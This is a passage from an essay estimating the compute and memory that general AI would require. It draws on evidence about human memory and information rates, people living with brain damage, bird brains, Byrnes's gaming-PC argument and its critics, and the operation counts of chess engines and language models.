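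The facts also don't have to be stored in the network. An AI that can search a disk or a library needs parameters only for the knowledge it uses constantly and for knowing how to find the rest. The system must still have access to all 10^10 bits, but data on a disk uses no FLOP/s until the program reads it.

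## Evidence from human performance, injured brains and animals

Psychologists know a great deal about what people can do, but it is hard to work out from this how much computing a mind needs. *Vision*, a 1982 book by the neuroscientist David Marr, explains why by separating three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what method it uses, and what physical parts carry out the method. One of his examples was a cash register, which computes sums. It may add the digits column by column, and its parts may be metal wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil can use the same method with different parts.

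Knowing what a system computes doesn't tell you how much computation it uses, because that depends on the method. To add 800 to 900, you can count upwards from 900, which takes 800 steps, or add the digits in columns, which takes three. Experiments can help show which method a person uses. If someone takes longer when the number being added is larger, they are probably counting. But that doesn't show how many steps a machine would need, because the machine might add in columns.

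### How much people remember

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist of Landauer's limit) estimated, without assuming anything about synapses, how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, which can detect even a vague memory. In many of the experiments, a second group answered the same questions without having seen or heard the material, so he could subtract the score an intelligent person would get by guessing. He then converted the difference into bits and divided it by the time people had spent memorising.

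People remembered close to two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to slightly more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes, which Merkle thinks is probably right to within an order of magnitude. Earlier estimates were far higher. The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at 10^20 bits by counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime, and estimates based on the number of synapses started at about 10^13. Merkle concluded that the hardware available in 1988 might be nearly enough for a machine with human abilities, if people knew how to organise it.

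The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, or working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. The tests could also detect only the details people were asked about. He made the limits of his figure clear in the title of a follow-up note, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). An estimate of storage also doesn't establish the number of operations.

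Later estimates of what people learn are also small. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated what an average English-speaking adult knows about the language, including its sounds, words, meanings and grammar. Their best guess was 12.5 million bits, most of it word meanings and very little of it grammar. To reach that total by age 18, a child must learn nearly 2,000 bits a day.

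In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated a generous upper limit on how much a person can learn in a lifetime. They argue that people can take in and remember at most about 10 bits per second. Someone who did this day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3×10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. The earlier example of a general AI's knowledge, 10^10 bits, is between this limit and Landauer's estimate. But if each of the brain's 10^14 synapses can store 5 bits, together they could hold about 50 terabytes, 10,000 times as much as Zheng and Meister think a person ever needs to store.

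They conclude that the brain has plenty of room to store information inefficiently. If so, the number of synapses is a poor guide to how many parameters an AI needs, which weakens Wright and colleagues' argument for much larger networks. But synapses also process signals, and the brain may need many of them for that even if it could store its knowledge in far fewer.

### Ten bits per second

The figure of 10 bits per second comes from measurements of many activities. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister ignore variation in how hard or exactly when the typist strikes each key, because it doesn't affect the text.

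People who only have to take in information are not much faster. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Across all the activities surveyed, estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits per second.

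The senses take in far more information than the typist produces. A single cone cell, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion, roughly 100 million times the typist's output. The gap is smaller at the optic nerve, though estimates differ. Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, whereas *The restless brain* puts the figure at only a million. On the lower figure, the optic nerve still carries 100,000 times as much information as behaviour expresses.

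Cases of extraordinary memory don't clearly disprove such a low rate. One artist is famous for painting whole cities after a helicopter flight. Zheng and Meister suppose that he remembers 1,000 buildings after 45 minutes in the air and draws each correctly in one of 1,000 possible styles. That would be about 10,000 bits, or 4 per second, and in reality he gets some details wrong. A 1970 report described a person who could mentally combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days, which implies a higher rate of about 100 bits per second. Nobody has published a confirmation, and even that rate would be tiny compared with what the eye takes in.

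A stronger objection is that the measurements leave out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes a similar point about the cube. A skilled solver chooses only a few turns a second, but each turn also depends on precise control of muscles and joints, constant correction by touch and sight, and the cube's mechanics. None of this adds to the measured rate, because it all carries out the same choice. Speech is similar, since a few words can convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's language and knowledge.

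The bigger problem for hardware estimates is that a short question with a short answer can still require an enormous amount of computing, as when finding the prime factors of a large number. Meister raises this example himself in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), but sees no positive evidence that the tasks people perform are like this.

Even recognising an object takes a lot of computation for each bit of output. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses 10^10 FLOP to assign an image to one of 1,000 categories. Its answer contains about 10 bits, so each bit takes about 10^9 FLOP. At that rate, producing 10 bits per second would require 10^10 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the lowest estimate for the brain. If each bit took 10^14 FLOP, the same output would require 10^15 FLOP/s. Measurements of behaviour don't show which figure is closer to the truth, so they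 can't establish whether the requirement is low or high.

Zheng and Meister also look at how many neurons particular tasks need. A simulated circuit of 2,000 simple neurons reproduces many features of decision-making in monkeys, and nobody designed it to be as small as possible. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Yet people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, which Meister described to Scientific American as "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about."

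Those neurons may not all be wasted. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain may need them to switch between thousands of small tasks a day and send the right information to each. Making tea, for instance, involves about 45 such tasks. If they are right, much of the prefrontal cortex does necessary work that laboratory experiments with simple, repetitive choices miss.

### Living with half a cerebrum

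Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one cerebral hemisphere, half of the largest part of the brain. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) covers children who had this operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. Of these children, 53 had test scores from before and after surgery, on a scale where the general population averages 100.

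| Cause of the seizures | Children | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, a disease that usually damages one hemisphere | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia, abnormal development before birth | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes and malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

For 34 of the 53 children, IQ changed by less than 15 points. Eleven had larger falls and eight had larger gains.

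These results don't show that a healthy hemisphere is dispensable, because the hemisphere the children lost was diseased and may have contributed little or even interfered with the other one. Stopping the seizures may also have compensated for some of the loss. Schmidlechner, Zaddach and colleagues (2023), in *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery*, reviewed 57 studies of many kinds of operation. In the studies that allowed a comparison, children whose seizures stopped gained about 5.6 IQ points on average, while those whose seizures continued gained about 0.2.

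The most successful patients are better evidence about a minimum than the averages, because a single exception is enough to refute a claimed minimum. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* reports on three adults without a working right hemisphere whose IQs averaged about 94, compared with 99 for four healthy adults. All three patients had finished high school. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes a series of patients who each had one hemisphere surgically disconnected. Six of them (26%) had significant cognitive impairment, but two others had completed university and held driving licences.

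Some of these people had surgery as small children, when the brain reorganises itself most easily, but good outcomes do not always depend on being young. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning man who lost the use of almost a whole hemisphere to a stroke as an adult. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* mentions that a person born with only one hemisphere can develop maps of both the left and right halves of the visual field in it, whereas each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half.

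The remaining hemisphere still has limits. The three adults in *Reorganization of the Social Brain* scored about 100 on verbal tests but 84 on perceptual ones, where the healthy adults averaged about 95. Neurologists describe a "crowding effect", in which language moves into the right hemisphere after damage to the left and other abilities there suffer. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* looked for signs of it in the brain wiring of 22 people after this kind of surgery. One would expect crowding if the second hemisphere normally does useful work.

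Even the best outcomes are evidence about only a small reduction in computation. Losing a hemisphere removes half of the cortex but only about a tenth of the brain's neurons, because most neurons are in the cerebellum, which surgeons leave in place. If surgery halved the brain's computation from 10^15 to 5×10^14 FLOP/s, a defender of a brain-scale minimum could halve the proposed minimum.

### A missing cerebellum and a disputed student

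People born without a cerebellum lack far more neurons, since it normally contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion. In 2014 doctors in China reported that a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea had no cerebellum. She hadn't spoken intelligibly until she was about six or walked until about seven, and her speech was still slurred and her walk unsteady, but she had married and had a child. The condition affects people to very different degrees, and some have serious intellectual disabilities.

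Her case suggests that someone can live a fairly ordinary life with about a fifth of the usual number of neurons. But the reduction in computation is probably much smaller. The cerebellum's many tiny cells have few synapses each, so leaving them out would lower Carlsmith's estimate by far less than a factor of five. The case fits Byrnes's view that much of the cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, though her difficulties with speech and movement show that the workaround is useful.

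The most dramatic claims concern hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the brain and enlarges its cavities. In 1980 the journal *Science* ran a news article about the British paediatrician John Lorber, headlined "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?" Lorber described a mathematics student at the University of Sheffield with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree. In the student's scan, the brain tissue around the fluid seemed about a millimetre thick instead of the usual 4.5 centimetres. Lorber guessed that the student's brain weighed between 50 and 150 grams, compared with the normal 1.5 kilograms or so.

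If Lorber was right, the student did very well with between a tenth and a thirtieth of the usual brain tissue. That would be by far the strongest evidence of this kind, but nobody weighed the brain or counted its neurons, and scans from the 1970s were crude and hard to interpret. Fluid that builds up slowly can also stretch and squash tissue without destroying it, so a thin layer may contain many more neurons than its thickness suggests. French doctors described a better-documented but less impressive case in *The Lancet* in 2007. The patient, a 44-year-old civil servant with a family, had hugely enlarged cavities in his brain and an IQ of 75. These cases show that the brain can tolerate severe distortion, but not how much computation it lost.

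### Brain size and test scores

Among healthy people, those with larger brains tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24, which means that brain volume statistically accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in scores. Many people with smaller-than-average brains therefore score well above average.

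This is a reason to doubt that ability depends mainly on the amount of brain tissue. But healthy adult brains usually differ in volume by less than a factor of two, and they share the same basic design. The correlation therefore gives some idea of how a little more or less tissue affects that design, but not of what would happen with a thousandth of the tissue or a different design. Volume is also only a rough measure of computation, since two brains of the same size can differ in how many neurons they have and how often those neurons fire.

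### Crows and parrots

Brain size varies much more between species. Extra weight makes flight harder, and birds have small brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species and found them packed unusually tightly. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, a hundredth of a human brain, but has about 2.2 billion neurons, a fortieth of the human number. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds most closely to the cortex. That is slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, although the monkey's whole brain is about four times as heavy.

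Some of these birds solve problems that people once associated mainly with apes. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull insects out of holes. Alex, an African grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for decades, could name colours and shapes, count small sets of objects, and say whether two things were the same or different. In experiments by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, ravens chose a tool they would need later instead of a less useful object, even when they had to wait 17 hours to use it.

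Researchers disagree about how much understanding this behaviour requires. The ethologist Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simple simulated learner, which gradually attaches value to objects that have led to rewards, could reproduce the main results of the raven experiments. If ravens learn the same way, their performance is weaker evidence of planning, and behaviour that looks like planning can need very little computation.

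The birds make it harder to argue that sophisticated cognition needs a large brain. They do not refute a brain-scale minimum for general AI, because no bird can learn to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. A defender of the minimum might even count them as support, because strong selection for bird brains that are both light and capable still did not produce a general learner with a fortieth of our neurons.

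Long-finned pilot whales cast doubt on that argument's assumption that ravens lack human abilities because their brains are too small. The whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which is more than twice the human number, yet nobody has found that they can do the range of things people can. Evidently, something other than the number of neurons matters, such as how they are connected, what the animal learns from others, or whether it has language and hands. Ravens may lack some of these too, so their failure to match us does not show that a brain with a fortieth of our neurons is too small for general intelligence.

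## Engineering estimates that less than a brain is enough

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes asks whether a general AI could run on an ordinary gaming PC. He imagines that people have known for about three years how to build an AI that can do science as well as von Neumann, and have spent that time making it more efficient without much help from the AI itself.

He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would then run this AI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Allowing for ten years of better chips and a fivefold slower AI raises his confidence by only ten percentage points, so most of his remaining doubt must be about errors much larger than a factor of five or ten.

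### Counting operations

Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what the AI would need. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses but prefers its lower values. He takes 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15, because the larger number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that gives every neuron as many synapses as a pyramidal cell in the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. That leaves 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second.

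Byrnes allows one FLOP per spike, where Carlsmith allows up to 100. He bases this on a model of dendrites in which synapses work in small clusters. In a simplified version, a cluster triggers a local electrical event only if all ten of its synapses receive a spike at the same moment, and each cluster does this independently of the others. A program can imitate that with yes-or-no logic, which should take far less than one FLOP per spike. Byrnes strongly suspects that real dendrites also do other things, so he calls the model suggestive.

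His upper bound is therefore 10^14 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3×10^13, slightly less than the top of his range and about eight times the bottom. He disregards the shortfall because he then divides the figure by roughly 100 for not having to simulate neurons. He illustrates this reduction with the calculator and the games console but does not derive it.

The card would be 12 times too slow if the true requirement were Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, and 1,200 times too slow if it were 10^17, the top of his range.

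Most of this argument is about how little the brain computes, not about doing the same work with less. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the card has eight times the brain's computing power, and a general AI that needed the whole card would be consistent with a brain-scale minimum. Byrnes's estimate falls clearly below the brain only because of the hundredfold reduction, which is the least supported number in the calculation.

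Chess gives some independent reason to expect a reduction of some size. Byrnes quotes Christiano's 2018 remark that a program with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than any human. By Byrnes's rough check, an AlphaZero-type chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. People used to think chess drew on all of a person's intelligence. Christiano expects science to make better use of the human brain than chess does, but he thinks nobody knows how much better.

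When Byrnes made his estimate, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had given a median of 3×10^17 FLOP/s for an AI at human parity, measured five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times his upper bound. He suspects that part of the difference arises because the Metaculus test was much easier than matching von Neumann, and an enormous language model might pass it by brute force. But an easier test cannot raise the minimum, because an AI that passes the harder test should also pass the easier one. If his explanation is right, the forecasters were predicting how much computing power companies will use, which can be far more than the minimum.

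### Counting memory

A chip needs enough memory to hold the AI's knowledge as well as enough speed to run it. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of any graphics card. Byrnes argues that the knowledge in those synapses would fit into about 10 gigabytes.

He reaches this estimate by comparing people with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it contains roughly 100 times as much knowledge as any one person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and the other things people write about. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take about one gigabyte. He thinks at least a tenth of the cortex is devoted to it, so the whole cortex should hold no more than about 10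 gigabytes.

As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which he thinks is too much, if anything. Zheng and Meister's limit of less than 4 gigabytes for a century of constant learning is of the same order of magnitude.

On these figures, the brain uses about a thousand synapses for each bit it stores. Byrnes finds this believable because synapses also take part in calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. His clearest example is the visual cortex, which consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling its own piece of the visual field. Each patch presumably has to learn for itself how to detect an edge, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and he has no equally neat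 explanation for most of the rest.

The card can read about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it could go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes has no tight argument that this is enough for thinking at human speed, but he considers it very likely. People do not seem to consult everything they know each time they have a thought. In his example, Alice shows Bob a painting and asks what it reminds him of. Bob has no idea until she mentions a drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the likeness at once. If his brain had been comparing the painting with every memory he had, he would not have needed the hint.

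### The correction to 100 gigabytes

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that that much English text would take about 3 gigabytes if compressed well, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes decided that his 10-gigabyte limit looked shaky and that he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes.

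He did not change his odds, explaining in a footnote that the new figure has no strong consequences because he had already left plenty of room for error. That conclusion seems too quick for the computer he chose. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of the 100 gigabytes would have to be stored in the PC's ordinary memory, from which the card can fetch only about 30 gigabytes per second. Reading everything once would take two or three seconds instead of a hundredth of a second. The estimate for a single PC would then depend heavily on the point about Bob and the painting. The estimate could still hold if each thought draws on a small part of what the AI knows and the program can find that part without searching the rest.

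The correction does much less to weaken the broader claim that modest hardware is enough. Five of these cards could together hold 100 gigabytes, and each could read its share 50 times a second. Byrnes also points out that in 2023 anyone could rent eight linked data-centre chips for less than $10 an hour.

Peek may not be a good guide to how much storage general intelligence requires. His case suggests that a brain can store more than Byrnes first thought, but most people are general learners even though they cannot recite a single book. Even 9,000 books come to only about 9 gigabytes of plain text.

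Byrnes's other correction is harder to dismiss. He says he had been careless about the difference between the useful information a system has stored and the capacity it needs. He now pictures the cortex as tracking a vast number of unlikely hypotheses alongside the beliefs a person acts on, in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. An AI that has finished learning could discard the extra capacity, but Byrnes thinks a real general AI must keep learning while it works.

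He answers that updating all these hypotheses probably accounts for fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses. The AI could do most of its thinking with a compact store of its main beliefs and consult the larger store only occasionally. If memory became a bottleneck, he expects researchers would find ways around it. These guesses are reasonable, but nobody has written the algorithm they are about.

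### Compression and computation

Cannell read a draft of the essay and objected that if human memory can be compressed that much, using the compressed memory should take more computation, which Byrnes had not allowed for. Byrnes lowered his odds slightly in response.

Software often involves this trade-off between storage and computation. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene compactly, but the program has to use every parameter to work out the colour of a single point. A large index takes up much more space, but the program can find the point in a few steps. The commenter thinks the brain is like the index because each thought uses a small fraction of the brain's synapses, so the brain needs a lot of storage but few operations.

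This is a serious problem for the calculation, because the operation count and the memory size may apply to different machines. Byrnes bases his operation count on the brain's extensive wiring, but his memory size on a compressed version of what that wiring contains. If Cannell is right, a machine with 10 gigabytes of memory might need far more than 10^14 FLOP/s, and one that runs on 10^14 FLOP/s might need far more memory.

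Graphics cards are also poorly suited to running the sprawling version. They reach their advertised speed by multiplying full tables of numbers, and a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. The commenter estimates that a card would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to process the table with its zeros included. Even if the program could skip the zeros, it would have to read about 10^14 bytes per second, which would take 100 cards.

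Byrnes replies that if compact storage required much more computation, GPT-3 should need far more operations than the brain to do a similar amount of thinking. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3×10^11 FLOP, and treats it as loosely equivalent to one thought. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would perform 3×10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. On these numbers, GPT-3 uses a tenth as much computation.

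The commenter puts the two passes nearer 8×10^11 FLOP and notes that the brain's rate might be only 10^13 FLOP/s. GPT-3 would then use nearly three times as much compute as the brain, which is about equal given how rough the numbers are. That is still evidence against an enormous penalty for compact storage, at least for language. But the commenter adds that the brain learned language from far less data and may need its extra capacity to do that.

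Cannell also doubted that GPT-3 could know 100 times as much as a person, since people are more capable. Byrnes thinks people are more capable because they are better at working out how to do things they have never learned, which does not depend mainly on stored knowledge.

Another commenter says that the memory estimate is "essentially assuming the conclusion". The estimate relies on the assumption that a 2022 language model already stored everything needed for human-level language ability, but the capacity needed for human-level ability is what is in dispute. Byrnes asks what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain, since he believes that programs that recognise speech, analyse images or control robots all compress to less than a gigabyte. The commenter has no examples but suggests that preparing knowledge for future use might multiply the space it takes, as it does in many ordinary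 programs.

The commenter seems right about the logic. Byrnes estimates how much people know and assumes that the ability to use this knowledge well needs little additional storage. It is fair for him to ask anyone who insists on 100 terabytes what the missing gigabytes contain, but they could be necessary even if no one can say what they contain.

Byrnes ranks the ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. His first worry is that researchers will miss one of the brain's principles, followed by possibilities nobody has thought of, and then by the possibility that his memory argument is confused and an AI will need 10 to 100 terabytes after all. In the comments, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated the cost of that last case. Copying 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each would take 68 terabytes, or about 960 data-centre chips costing perhaps $50 million, which the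 engineer called easily affordable for an AI company. This is an estimate of what would be enough to imitate the brain connection by connection, and like Byrnes's figure, it is not a minimum.

### A 1982 processor and a 1995 home computer

Yudkowsky thinks far less would be enough. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published in 2022, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level general intelligence to run at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also said he would not be surprised if the best humans could ever do was run general AI on a home computer from 1995. He thought it might take people a hundred or a thousand years to get close to that.

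His remark about the 286 concerns the strict floor, since it allows for a programmer much cleverer than any human. For the 1995 computer he assumes human programmers, but gives them enough time to develop methods well beyond those we can foresee. Neither remark implies that anyone will soon run general AI on such a machine, and Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

One objection is that an early 286 processor had too few clock cycles per pixel to recognise objects in video by the usual methods. A small black-and-white video of 320 by 240 pixels, at 25 frames per second, contains about 1.9 million pixels per second. The fastest early 286 ran at 12.5 million clock cycles per second, which leaves six or seven cycles per pixel. Adding a number from memory took about seven cycles, and multiplying took longer. The processor therefore could not do even one multiplication per pixel,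 and recognising objects normally takes many.

This is a lower bound for a program that has to process every pixel. But a program can check one pixel in 16 until it finds something interesting and then examine only that part of the picture, which leaves about 100 cycles for each pixel in the first search. Human eyes work similarly, seeing sharply only near the centre of the gaze. General AI may not need video at all, since blind people can do nearly all kinds of cognitive work. Two million operations per second is also about a five-millionth of the lowest estimate for the brain.

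Byrnes also objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. He suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to be enough, and that the processor is too slow to make up for the shortage by working things out again each time.

The limit of 16 megabytes is certain, but a mind may not need more. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that what an adult knows about English takes up 1.5 megabytes, which would fit easily. Thomas Landauer's estimate for everything a person remembers is more than 16 megabytes, although the program could keep some of it on a disk. The objection about memory also applies to most home computers of 1995, which were much faster than a 286 but usually had no more than 16 megabytes.

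A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that it would be very hard to prove that a 1995 home computer couldn't start the process that leads to general AI. Such a computer could hold the whole genome of *Pelagibacter ubique*, a marine bacterium with 1.3 million base pairs, along with a simple model of the atoms in its largest protein. A program running on it might therefore be able to design better hardware and move there. But if the program became a general AI only after moving, the general AI would have run only on the better hardware, which the old computer had merely helped design.

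### "Foom & Doom"

In June 2025, Byrnes made a bolder prediction in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks one gaming graphics card, or something like it, will be enough to train a new kind of AI from scratch as well as to run it. This AI would learn as the brain does, and he expects it to bring about "foom", slang for a very sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.

He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which he regards as running one more or less uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this design invented farming, computers and rockets without modification. Performance also scales differently with computing power in different machine learning methods, so he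 sees no reason why the curves for today's methods should apply to a new one.

These are arguments that the algorithm is simple, but a simple algorithm can still need a lot of computing. A program of a few lines can take centuries to finish. Byrnes refers readers to his 2023 essay for the amount of computing, so the later prediction is not independent evidence.

Byrnes predicts that training will take a thousandth of the computing that companies used for language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP for comparison, so his figure is 2×10^22. That is about what a brain performs in 20 years, which he puts at between 6×10^21 and 6×10^22 FLOP. An RTX 4090 running constantly at 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s would need more than seven years to perform 2×10^22 FLOP. Byrnes says training on a single card might take "many months", which would require a smaller total or faster, less precise arithmetic. He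 expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks.

Byrnes does not expect language models to reach superintelligence. He compares the undiscovered core of intelligence to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote but might have an elegant proof.

A commenter on the essay disputes how quickly the requirement would fall. The commenter expects early versions of any new method to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000, and predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a far larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The commenter points to Go, where going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play probably took 30 to 300 times more computing. If this is right,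 the first general AIs could in practice need at least as much computing as the brain, though that requirement could disappear soon afterwards.

### Estimates without a program

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a post from May 2026, names Yudkowsky, Byrnes and its own author as people who have estimated that a current high-end PC, or something less powerful, could probably run general AI. Their agreement is limited evidence, because nobody can test the estimates until someone finds an algorithm for general AI.

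Byrnes's count of operations could in principle become a proof that his card is fast enough. The brain is a working general learner, so if a program could reproduce its work with 8×10^13 FLOP/s, general AI would need no more than that. To establish this, neuroscientists would have to confirm the number of synapses, the firing rate and the figure of one FLOP per spike. Even then, the proof would show only that a brain's worth of computing is enough and that this amount is small. To show that less than a brain is enough, Byrnes would have to justify the hundredfold reduction, which he supports only with analogies.

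The case for a minimum is no stronger. Byrnes's critics give good reasons to think he underestimated the memory, or the resources needed to use it, but their larger figures describe what particular designs would need. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* draws a comparison with nuclear safety, where engineers can calculate how much uranium is safe to keep in one place. No one can do the equivalent calculation for computers. The post calls it almost certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory, is too small for a dangerous general AI, and that any of the world's ten largest supercomputers is big enough. Those machines differ in speed by more than twelve orders of magnitude, and all but the very highest published estimates of the brain's computation fall between them.

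## How much compute working AI systems use

We can estimate roughly how many operations per second an existing AI system performs from the size of its network and how fast it runs. We can't measure this for a general AI, because none exists. But some existing systems now do work that takes people years to learn, so their computing is worth comparing with the estimates for the brain.

### Chess and crows

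Byrnes compares the size of AlphaZero's chess network, which has fewer than 50 million parameters, with that of a bee's brain, which has perhaps a billion synapses. But a small network can still use a lot of computing if it runs many times a second. Byrnes bases his figure on guesses that a closely related network, AlphaGo Zero, has 23 million or 46 million parameters. A network of this kind applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so with 23 million parameters it needs about 3×10^9 FLOP to evaluate one position. AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions a second while choosing a move, which comes to about 2.4×10^14 FLOP/s, or roughly a quarter of Carlsmith's central figure for a whole human brain.

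AlphaZero was also much stronger than it needed to be to beat people. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 and a performance rating of 2898, higher than any rating a person has held. It ran on a mobile phone whose processor completed about half a billion cycles per second. If each cycle counts as one operation, that is about 1/20,000 of the lowest estimate of the brain's operations per second.

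The brain's way of playing chess is therefore far from the most efficient. Christiano's argument for a minimum compute requirement depends on the brain being close to optimal at some task, so chess doesn't support it. But humans didn't evolve to play chess, and a defender of the minimum can reasonably say that the brain is more efficient at tasks such as seeing, talking and planning.

In 2018 Christiano drew a bolder lesson from chess, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He thought cheap AIs at about the level of crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work, though another significant part needs much more sophistication. He also called it "totally conceivable" that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would be far better than people at both. A raven has about a fortieth as many neurons as a human. If computing needs are proportional to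 neuron count and the human brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a raven-sized system would need about 2.5×10^13 FLOP/s.

Christiano was describing a possibility, not making an estimate. The fact that chess proved easy for computers should make us distrust our sense of which tasks are hard, but it doesn't show that science is like chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. Mathematics has some of the same advantages because a computer can check a proof, but much of the rest of science has nothing comparable.

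### Operations per token

Language models are the closest thing to general AI that anyone has built. They read and write text in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the network multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, for each parameter, which gives a simple rule:

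FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

The rule counts active parameters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for any one token.

A model with 40 billion active parameters that produces 100 tokens a second performs 2 × (4×10^10) × 100 = 8×10^12 FLOP/s. That is 1/125 of Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 and slightly less than the lowest estimate for the brain, 10^13.

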